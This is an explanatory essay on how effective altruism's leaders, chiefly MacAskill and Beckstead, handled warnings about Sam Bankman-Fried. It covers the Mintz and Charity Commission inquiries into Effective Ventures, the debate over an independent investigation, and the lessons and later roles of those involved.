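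The full emails and the records of CEA's internal 2019 inquiry into CEA and Alameda would do much to settle this. MacAskill conducted part of that inquiry, according to one person contacted for it. Less evidence is available about Beckstead. TIME reports that he received the warnings but doesn't describe how he responded, and he declined to answer its questions.

### The alleged threat

Bouscal told TIME that in late 2018 she was waiting in Stockholm airport while Mac Aulay spoke to MacAskill on the phone. The two women talked as soon as the call ended. Bouscal got the impression that MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side and been hostile, and she said he "basically threatened Tara". Bouscal and Mac Aulay used to date and are still close friends.

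MacAskill said on Clearer Thinking that he had no memory of threatening anyone and was distressed to read the claim. He contacted the person involved, whom he did not name. He agreed that the conversation was heated, but said she did not think he had meant to intimidate her. He also remembered it being about something other than the Alameda split. One forum reader found it easy to believe that there had been an argument and no threat, but hard to believe that the argument was about something else. Another thought that some people who left Alameda had made misleading public statements about Bankman-Fried.

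The two versions can be partly reconciled, because an angry call from the movement's best-known figure could feel like a threat to someone who might want to work in the movement again, whatever he intended. They also differ on what the call was about, which is harder to reconcile unless they describe different calls. Bouscal's account of MacAskill's words seems to come from Mac Aulay, and MacAskill is also passing on what she told him, so a public account from her would do more to settle the matter than anything Bouscal or MacAskill could add.

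### What the warnings were worth by late 2021

The people who left in 2018 had claimed that Alameda would fail and that Bankman-Fried was reckless or worse. FTX's success was strong evidence against the first claim but weak evidence against the second, since dishonest people can also make a lot of money. MacAskill's defence is weakest on the second claim. The backing of big investors should have been some reassurance about Bankman-Fried's honesty, but MacAskill now believes that such firms are not especially good at detecting fraud and often have little reason to look for it. West admits that he knew Alameda's accounts were bad but failed to infer that FTX's would be too.

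A commenter on *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill's first post after the collapse, argued that the fund's leaders had more direct information than professional traders about Bankman-Fried's personality and inner circle. That seems right, and it means the leaders had less excuse for relying on the market's judgment.

Another commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* knew of people who had serious reservations throughout 2021, for reasons unrelated to the split. They worried that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly, partly to prop up the price of its own token. The commenter told one person all of this, but later found the person had forgotten most of it. The commenter also thought much of it may never have reached MacAskill, because people saw him as a supporter of Bankman-Fried.

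This commenter had also logged predictions. In November 2021 they put the risk of FTX customers losing their money at 10 percent a year, and in March 2022 they lowered it to 5 percent. FTX had survived a fall in the crypto market, raised money from the investment firm Sequoia and passed an audit. The commenter was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud, and lost some of their own savings when FTX failed.

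MacAskill cites a public forecast on Metaculus, a site that scores its users on their accuracy. In March 2022, its users gave a 1.3 percent chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year. This supports his claim that hardly anyone saw the collapse coming, but it shows only what people thought based on public information. The commenter's estimate that month was about four times as high. Even that was not enough reason to expect a crime, though it might have persuaded a charity to avoid close ties.

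Replying to the podcast in *What should the EA community learn from the FTX / SBF disaster?* (spencerg, 2024), Ryan Carey noted that Bankman-Fried had argued in writing in 2012 that stealing people's money to put it to better use would be a mistake because he might go to jail. Carey took this as a sign that Bankman-Fried did not take ordinary moral rules very seriously, but added that little of the evidence about his character was available or obvious in 2022.

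Any notes that MacAskill and Beckstead kept from late 2021 could show whether they weighed the old complaints before Beckstead took the job, or assumed that Bankman-Fried's success had disproved them.

### Former critics who came back

MacAskill relies heavily on former critics' later dealings with FTX and the fund as evidence. One forum commenter called this evidence "completely meaningless", arguing that staying close to Bankman-Fried gave people access to his money and that keeping away damaged their careers.

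That is fair for those who took grants or worked as regrantors, but not for people who put their own savings on the exchange. According to MacAskill on Clearer Thinking, one of the people who left had most of his life savings there, and nobody was paying him to take that risk. He must have thought FTX was sound, though not necessarily that its owner was honest.

It is harder to tell why some people stayed silent. An early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and his closeness to MacAskill discouraged people from speaking out. Another person said Bankman-Fried had told them "I could destroy you" and that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over them. A commenter on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* wrote that most of those involved had signed non-disclosure agreements in return for severance pay. West's agreement, however, did not stop him from criticising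 Bankman-Fried, who was fine with him telling job candidates not to join Alameda.

Private messages from 2021 and 2022 would help test MacAskill's argument, especially any in which former staff advised friends about working for the foundation. His argument holds up well if they were reassuring in private too, but mostly fails if they warned their friends and kept quiet around him.

### What the fund's leaders checked

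US prosecutors had already charged one of CEA's crypto donors, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, with failing to guard against money laundering. Semafor reported that CEA then announced it was drawing up a policy for vetting donors and had hired a firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. CEA did not say whether someone giving tens of millions would face closer scrutiny.

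Much less is known about how the Future Fund vetted its own donor. MacAskill writes in *Personal reflections on FTX* that knowing how badly FTX was governed would have helped far more than pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried. The company had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. MacAskill's remark suggests that he did not know this at the time. A commenter asked him what due diligence Beckstead had done by late 2021, and whether anyone on the team had asked about the board. MacAskill did not answer in the thread. Another reader objected that it was too much to expect anyone to remember such details.

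On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MacAskill described one check he made. While visiting the Bahamas in September 2022, he learned from Michael Lewis that Bankman-Fried was trying to raise money in Saudi Arabia. He found this odd, so he asked Singh, FTX's head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh said no. MacAskill was right to ask, but he asked a friend inside the company, who later pleaded guilty.

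Semafor gives the best excuse for the fund's leaders, which is that they lacked the expertise to judge the warning signs, and that investigating companies is a job for regulators and journalists. FTX could also have refused to open its books to a charity. But asking who sits on a company's board takes no expertise. The answer would have been a reason to tie the movement less closely to Bankman-Fried and to warn grantees that the money might stop, even though it would not have exposed the fraud.

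Beckstead had the greater duty to ask, because he ran the foundation from November 2021. MacAskill was a part-time adviser, but he also recommended Bankman-Fried to the public and sat on the board of a charity that took the fund's money. West prefers checks that run by default, so that nobody has to decide first whether a warning is serious enough. The fund's files from the winter of 2021–22 would show whether Beckstead made any such checks and what FTX told him.

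## The inquiries and MacAskill's public reflections

On 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill posted a Twitter thread, which he then copied to the EA Forum. He thought it more likely than not, from what was public, that FTX's leaders had used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda. He promised to apologise if new information cleared them. But if they had deceived people, he wrote, he did not know which was stronger, his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried or his "sadness and self-hatred for falling for this deception".

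In much of the thread, MacAskill argued that fraud went against everything effective altruism stood for. He pointed to passages in his own book, and to writing by others in the movement, that rejected the idea that good ends justify any means. Others had long worried that someone might use the movement's ideas to do harm. MacAskill had thought this "speculative and unlikely", but now said he had probably been wrong.

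One of the first people to reply told him that, given his position, it mattered more that he explain his own part in the story, which he did not do publicly until 17 months later.

### Why he said so little until 2024

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill explains the delay. He drafted a blog post soon after the collapse, but his personal legal advisers strongly opposed publishing it because people who talk about ongoing cases tend to regret it. They expected things to be clearer by January 2023, then kept moving the date. By March he felt ready and had written a post, but the law firm Mintz was then investigating EV's relationship with FTX and objected that his words might affect what other witnesses told its investigators. As he remembers it, the firm said his draft came close to making it consider resigning. EV generally followed Mintz's view but couldn't share its legal advice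 with him. On Clearer Thinking he added that he was still a trustee, so anything he said might have counted as a statement by the charity.

This accounts for most of the delay. Mintz finished in September 2023. MacAskill counts the remaining delay from December, by which time EV had also settled with the FTX estate, and attributes it to travel and to the schedule of Sam Harris, one of the two podcasters he had chosen to talk to. He writes that he still feels "pretty clueless" about what he and EV should have said, and when.

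Forum readers were divided. One, who had spent 20 years at a multinational, thought the lawyers were right to advise silence, because an early statement would have sounded defensive and tied the movement more closely to the crime. Another replied that companies that stay silent in a scandal also immediately cut ties with everyone close to it, guilty or not. This reader argued that the movement had stayed silent without cutting those ties, and that the more it declared its innocence without evidence, the guiltier it would look to outsiders. It is hard to fault MacAskill for taking advice that protected him. Whether silence was also right for EV is a separate question, because a charity's lawyers tend to give little weight to whether its supporters still trust it.

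### The Mintz investigation

EV hired Mintz shortly after the collapse. Jason Halperin, who led the work, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the Manhattan office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. In a message to the EA Forum, Halperin (2023) wrote that his team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of people and found no evidence that anyone at EV knew about the fraud. He noted that this was consistent with the trial testimony of Ellison, Wang and Singh, who said that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

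There is good evidence that MacAskill and Beckstead did not know about the fraud. Both were trustees of EV, so Mintz's published finding covers them, and three cooperating witnesses would have had strong reason to tell prosecutors about anyone else who knew. The finding does not address whether MacAskill and Beckstead had grounds to distrust Bankman-Fried even without knowing about the fraud.

EV has not released the report. It says publishing it could expose people who spoke in confidence and waive legal privileges it wants to keep. Because EV didn't publish the terms of the inquiry either, people still disagree about how broad it was. MacAskill describes it as an investigation of the relationship between the charity and FTX. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024), Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from EV's American board in 2023, calls it narrow and mostly about legal exposure.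 Rob Bensinger, who asked in *Why hasn’t EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024) why nobody had looked at the wider story, first wrote that the inquiry was purely about legal risk, but later corrected himself, guessing that it went somewhat further.

A forum commenter suggested a way to avoid much of this. EV could have published a list of questions in advance and had the investigator answer each one on a scale from "ruled out" to "almost certain". The suggested questions included whether anyone had tried to silence people with concerns about Bankman-Fried, and whether anyone had been negligent in vetting him as a donor. These answers would have revealed far less of what witnesses said than a full report.

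### The Charity Commission inquiry

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into EV's British arm on 19 December 2022. It had two subjects: whether the trustees had protected the charity's money, and how they had run it, including their relationships with funders and their handling of conflicts of interest. The Commission used its legal powers several times to obtain documents and information from the trustees and from third parties. (It also looked at how the charity had responded to a safeguarding matter that had nothing to do with FTX.)

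According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the trustees acted "diligently and quickly" once FTX failed. They set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 the charity held from FTX, and asked the National Crime Agency for a defence against money laundering, which protects people who must handle money that may come from crime. They also excluded the two trustees with FTX ties from decisions about the bankruptcy. The report identifies these two only as the chief executive of the FTX Foundation (Beckstead) and an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund (MacAskill).

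The report is more critical of the period before the collapse. It was not clear whether the two men were acting for the charity or for the foundation at any given time. The charity had rules on conflicts of interest, but gave trustees and staff no formal training or guidance on what counted as a conflict or how to raise one. It did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. It also did not follow some of its financial policies and had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

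The Commission found no evidence that any conflict of interest over FTX money had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Its press release (2024) reported no evidence of "any improper conduct by the trustees". Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the result as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That description is accurate but incomplete, because the Commission's report also describes weaknesses in the charity's governance. A charity with no formal way to record conflicts may leave little evidence of how it handled them.

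The inquiry did not cover EV's American arm, which had received most of the FTX money but was outside the Commission's remit.

Neither inquiry was meant to assess how the Future Fund had checked its donor, because the fund was never part of EV. Both would have cleared a trustee who didn't know about the fraud, even if that trustee had never asked any questions about FTX.

### The call for a public investigation

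Kagan wanted an external investigation with published results. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and been "uninterested in reforms or investigations" once the fraud came out. As a former board member, she had seen more than most critics, but she gave no details and named nobody.

That July, a pseudonymous forum user, AnonymousEAForumAccount, added public details about the case in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*. The user agreed that the movement's leaders almost certainly neither knew of the fraud nor should have foreseen it, but criticised them for being slow to state simple facts. Before founding Alameda, Bankman-Fried worked for CEA for about two months as director of development. By 2017 he was one of the four largest donors to 80,000 Hours, and had supplied at least a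 tenth of what it had raised in its first six years. He was also a major donor to CEA while MacAskill was its chief executive. On Clearer Thinking, MacAskill had said only that he thought Bankman-Fried's donations included both organisations.

None of this was improper, and the post says it would have been bizarre to refuse the money. But the relationship was older and closer than MacAskill's 2024 account suggests.

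The post also lists conflicts between press reports and leaders' statements, including over the 2018 warnings. It asks who saw the July 2022 Slack message about a possible investigation of Bankman-Fried, and what they did about it. According to the post, no leader had by then acknowledged the message except to deny having seen it.

Zach Robinson, who ran EV's American arm and then CEA, was not persuaded. He pointed out that courts and journalists had already examined much of what happened, and that most people with more to add had legal or reputational reasons to keep quiet. An investigator would have to promise them anonymity, and vague, anonymous findings would not restore trust. He also doubted that sceptics would believe an investigator from inside the movement or that members would be convinced by an outsider. EV had already spent more than $750,000 in legal fees on the Mintz investigation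 and related work.

Bensinger passed on a more mundane explanation from someone involved in the early response, who said that leaders were overworked, that old confidentiality agreements got in the way, and that a court might force an investigator to hand over what witnesses had said in private. The same person said many leaders thought they already knew what had happened and found it rather boring. Habryka, the head of Lightcone, accepted only part of this. He thought fear of bad publicity had led people to set such a high standard for any investigation that nobody would attempt one.

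Ben West, the former Alameda employee, also expected the results to be boring. He argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud and that no bank would rely on its executives hearing the right gossip. He preferred to look at whether companies founded to earn money for charity could adopt some of the controls that public companies have to follow. Habryka answered that the weakness of rumours was why he wanted an investigation. He said they were still the movement's main defence against bad actors, and that nobody would feel much need to replace them without a clear account of how they had failed. Another commenter, David Mathers, objected to the word "rumour" because people who had worked with Bankman-Fried were describing dishonesty they had seen themselves.

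West is probably right about fraud, but most of the critics were asking about the leaders' judgment, which better financial controls at future companies would not address. Robinson's point about witnesses is stronger, and may well rule out a full account of who told whom what. But it doesn't explain why EV, CEA or the former Future Fund team could not publish a chronology of their own dealings with Bankman-Fried, including any checks they made, since that would need no investigator and few witnesses.

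### The lessons MacAskill drew

MacAskill's most personal lesson is that he trusts people too readily. He was especially quick to assume that anyone who seemed to be part of the EA movement was honest. Before he joined the Future Fund, he asked a successful crypto investor with no ties to EA about Bankman-Fried, and the investor replied, "He is a god." MacAskill now thinks this sort of admiration affected his own view of Bankman-Fried.

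He generalises this into a rule against "EA exceptionalism". People who give a lot or avoid meat for moral reasons may be unusually generous, but without other evidence he would assume that they are about as likely to commit a crime as anyone similar. One forum commenter thought even this too kind, arguing that a tiny movement had produced more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history. That figure is weak evidence because it depends heavily on a single case. The commenter argued more convincingly that the movement was not just another victim, because it had supplied FTX with people, money and some of its ideas.

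MacAskill spends most time on the lesson that governance predicts misconduct better than character does. He takes this largely from *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes argues that white-collar criminals are often successful and widely admired before their crimes, and that many never weigh the risks and benefits. In his account, they slip into wrongdoing gradually, while the people around them still praise them and the people they hurt are far away. Singh fits this pattern. Everyone MacAskill had heard from described him as kind, thoughtful and honest, but he pleaded guilty.

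Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, disagreed with part of this. He thinks of the risk as character multiplied by incentives, and suggested that people with certain traits might be five or ten times as likely to do something terrible in a position of power. He had interviewed people who knew Bankman-Fried, several of whom called him very manipulative, and he suspects that Bankman-Fried feels little empathy or guilt. MacAskill agreed that such traits probably do multiply the risk, but he doubted that anyone could measure them as reliably as they could check whether a company has a board.

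That is persuasive as advice for the future, but it moves attention away from Bankman-Fried's character, which the people who left Alameda say they had warned about.

MacAskill had feared that the trial would reveal a spreadsheet weighing the costs and benefits of fraud. Nothing like that appeared, and the fraud did so much damage that no sensible utilitarian calculation could have supported it. He also found an old Facebook comment in which Bankman-Fried said it was obvious that ends don't justify means for fallible humans. MacAskill still worries that ethical ideas may have contributed less directly, for example through a habit of ignoring downsides or a feeling that doing good in one area earns some licence in another.

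As a result, MacAskill has changed how he presents the movement. He used to explain EA first and then correct the misconception that it means promoting wellbeing by any means. Now he wants the explanation to include respect for ordinary moral rules from the start, on the grounds that breaking them usually backfires and that utilitarianism may be false. He compares this to driving. If the limit is 30 miles an hour and everyone drives at 35, people in EA should now drive at 30, because onlookers trust them less. A commenter replied that Bankman-Fried had been driving at 60 while others watched, so the movement needed people willing to confront a reckless colleague more than it needed careful drivers. Another reader asked why Bankman-Fried's certainty about utilitarianism hadn't worried MacAskill, who has put his own credence in it at about 3 percent.

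MacAskill also applies the lesson about governance to AI companies. He disagrees with some people concerned about AI, who think the main thing is to have the "good guys" in charge of developing it. He thinks that matters, but less than oversight, feedback and incentives. He adds that recent events show how hard it is to design governance that actually checks power. Some forum readers doubted his judgment here. One took his account of Bankman-Fried's plan to put Twitter on a blockchain as a sign that the movement struggles to see through technology hype, which would be a bad weakness when dealing with AI companies. Others thought this criticism was unfair.

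His last lesson, drawn from his own overlapping roles, is to keep such roles separate. He says he is not the leader of effective altruism and that it shouldn't have one, though he has come to think CEA should take responsibility for coordinating it. Kagan, who agrees with him about little else here, also thinks confusion over who leads the movement has done a lot of harm.

### Departures and new roles

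MacAskill and Beckstead both resigned as trustees while the Charity Commission's inquiry was open. Everyone else who had been on EV's two boards in November 2022 eventually left too. EV hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff, and began running background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson admitted that these checks would probably not have exposed FTX, because their main tool relies on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. He also disclosed that some EV projects had spent money in 2022 that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid.

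Accounts differ on how much of the turnover was reform. In the Washington Post, Robinson presented the new leadership as part of a governance overhaul. But Kagan had left because she thought the leaders were not reforming enough, and Habryka says that nobody in the leadership lost their job over FTX.

The larger change was to EV itself, which announced in December 2023 that it would break up. CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and its other projects would become independent organisations. Under the old structure, a lawsuit over one project's donor or a public statement by one project's staff could threaten all of them. Several projects had left EV by October 2024.

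MacAskill said in 2024 that he would stay off boards for a while and concentrate on research, writing and advocacy. His new subject was how to govern a world in which advanced AI compresses centuries of technological change into a few years. He was interested in problems beyond keeping AI under control, such as what rights digital minds might deserve and whether automated armies and police would make coups easier.

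All but one of the other Future Fund team members also went on to AI-related work. Beckstead co-founded the Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety policy. Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI, left in 2024, published the widely read essay series *Situational Awareness* and started an investment fund. Balwit went to Anthropic, where she became chief of staff to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ramakrishnan, the exception, became a law professor at Yale.
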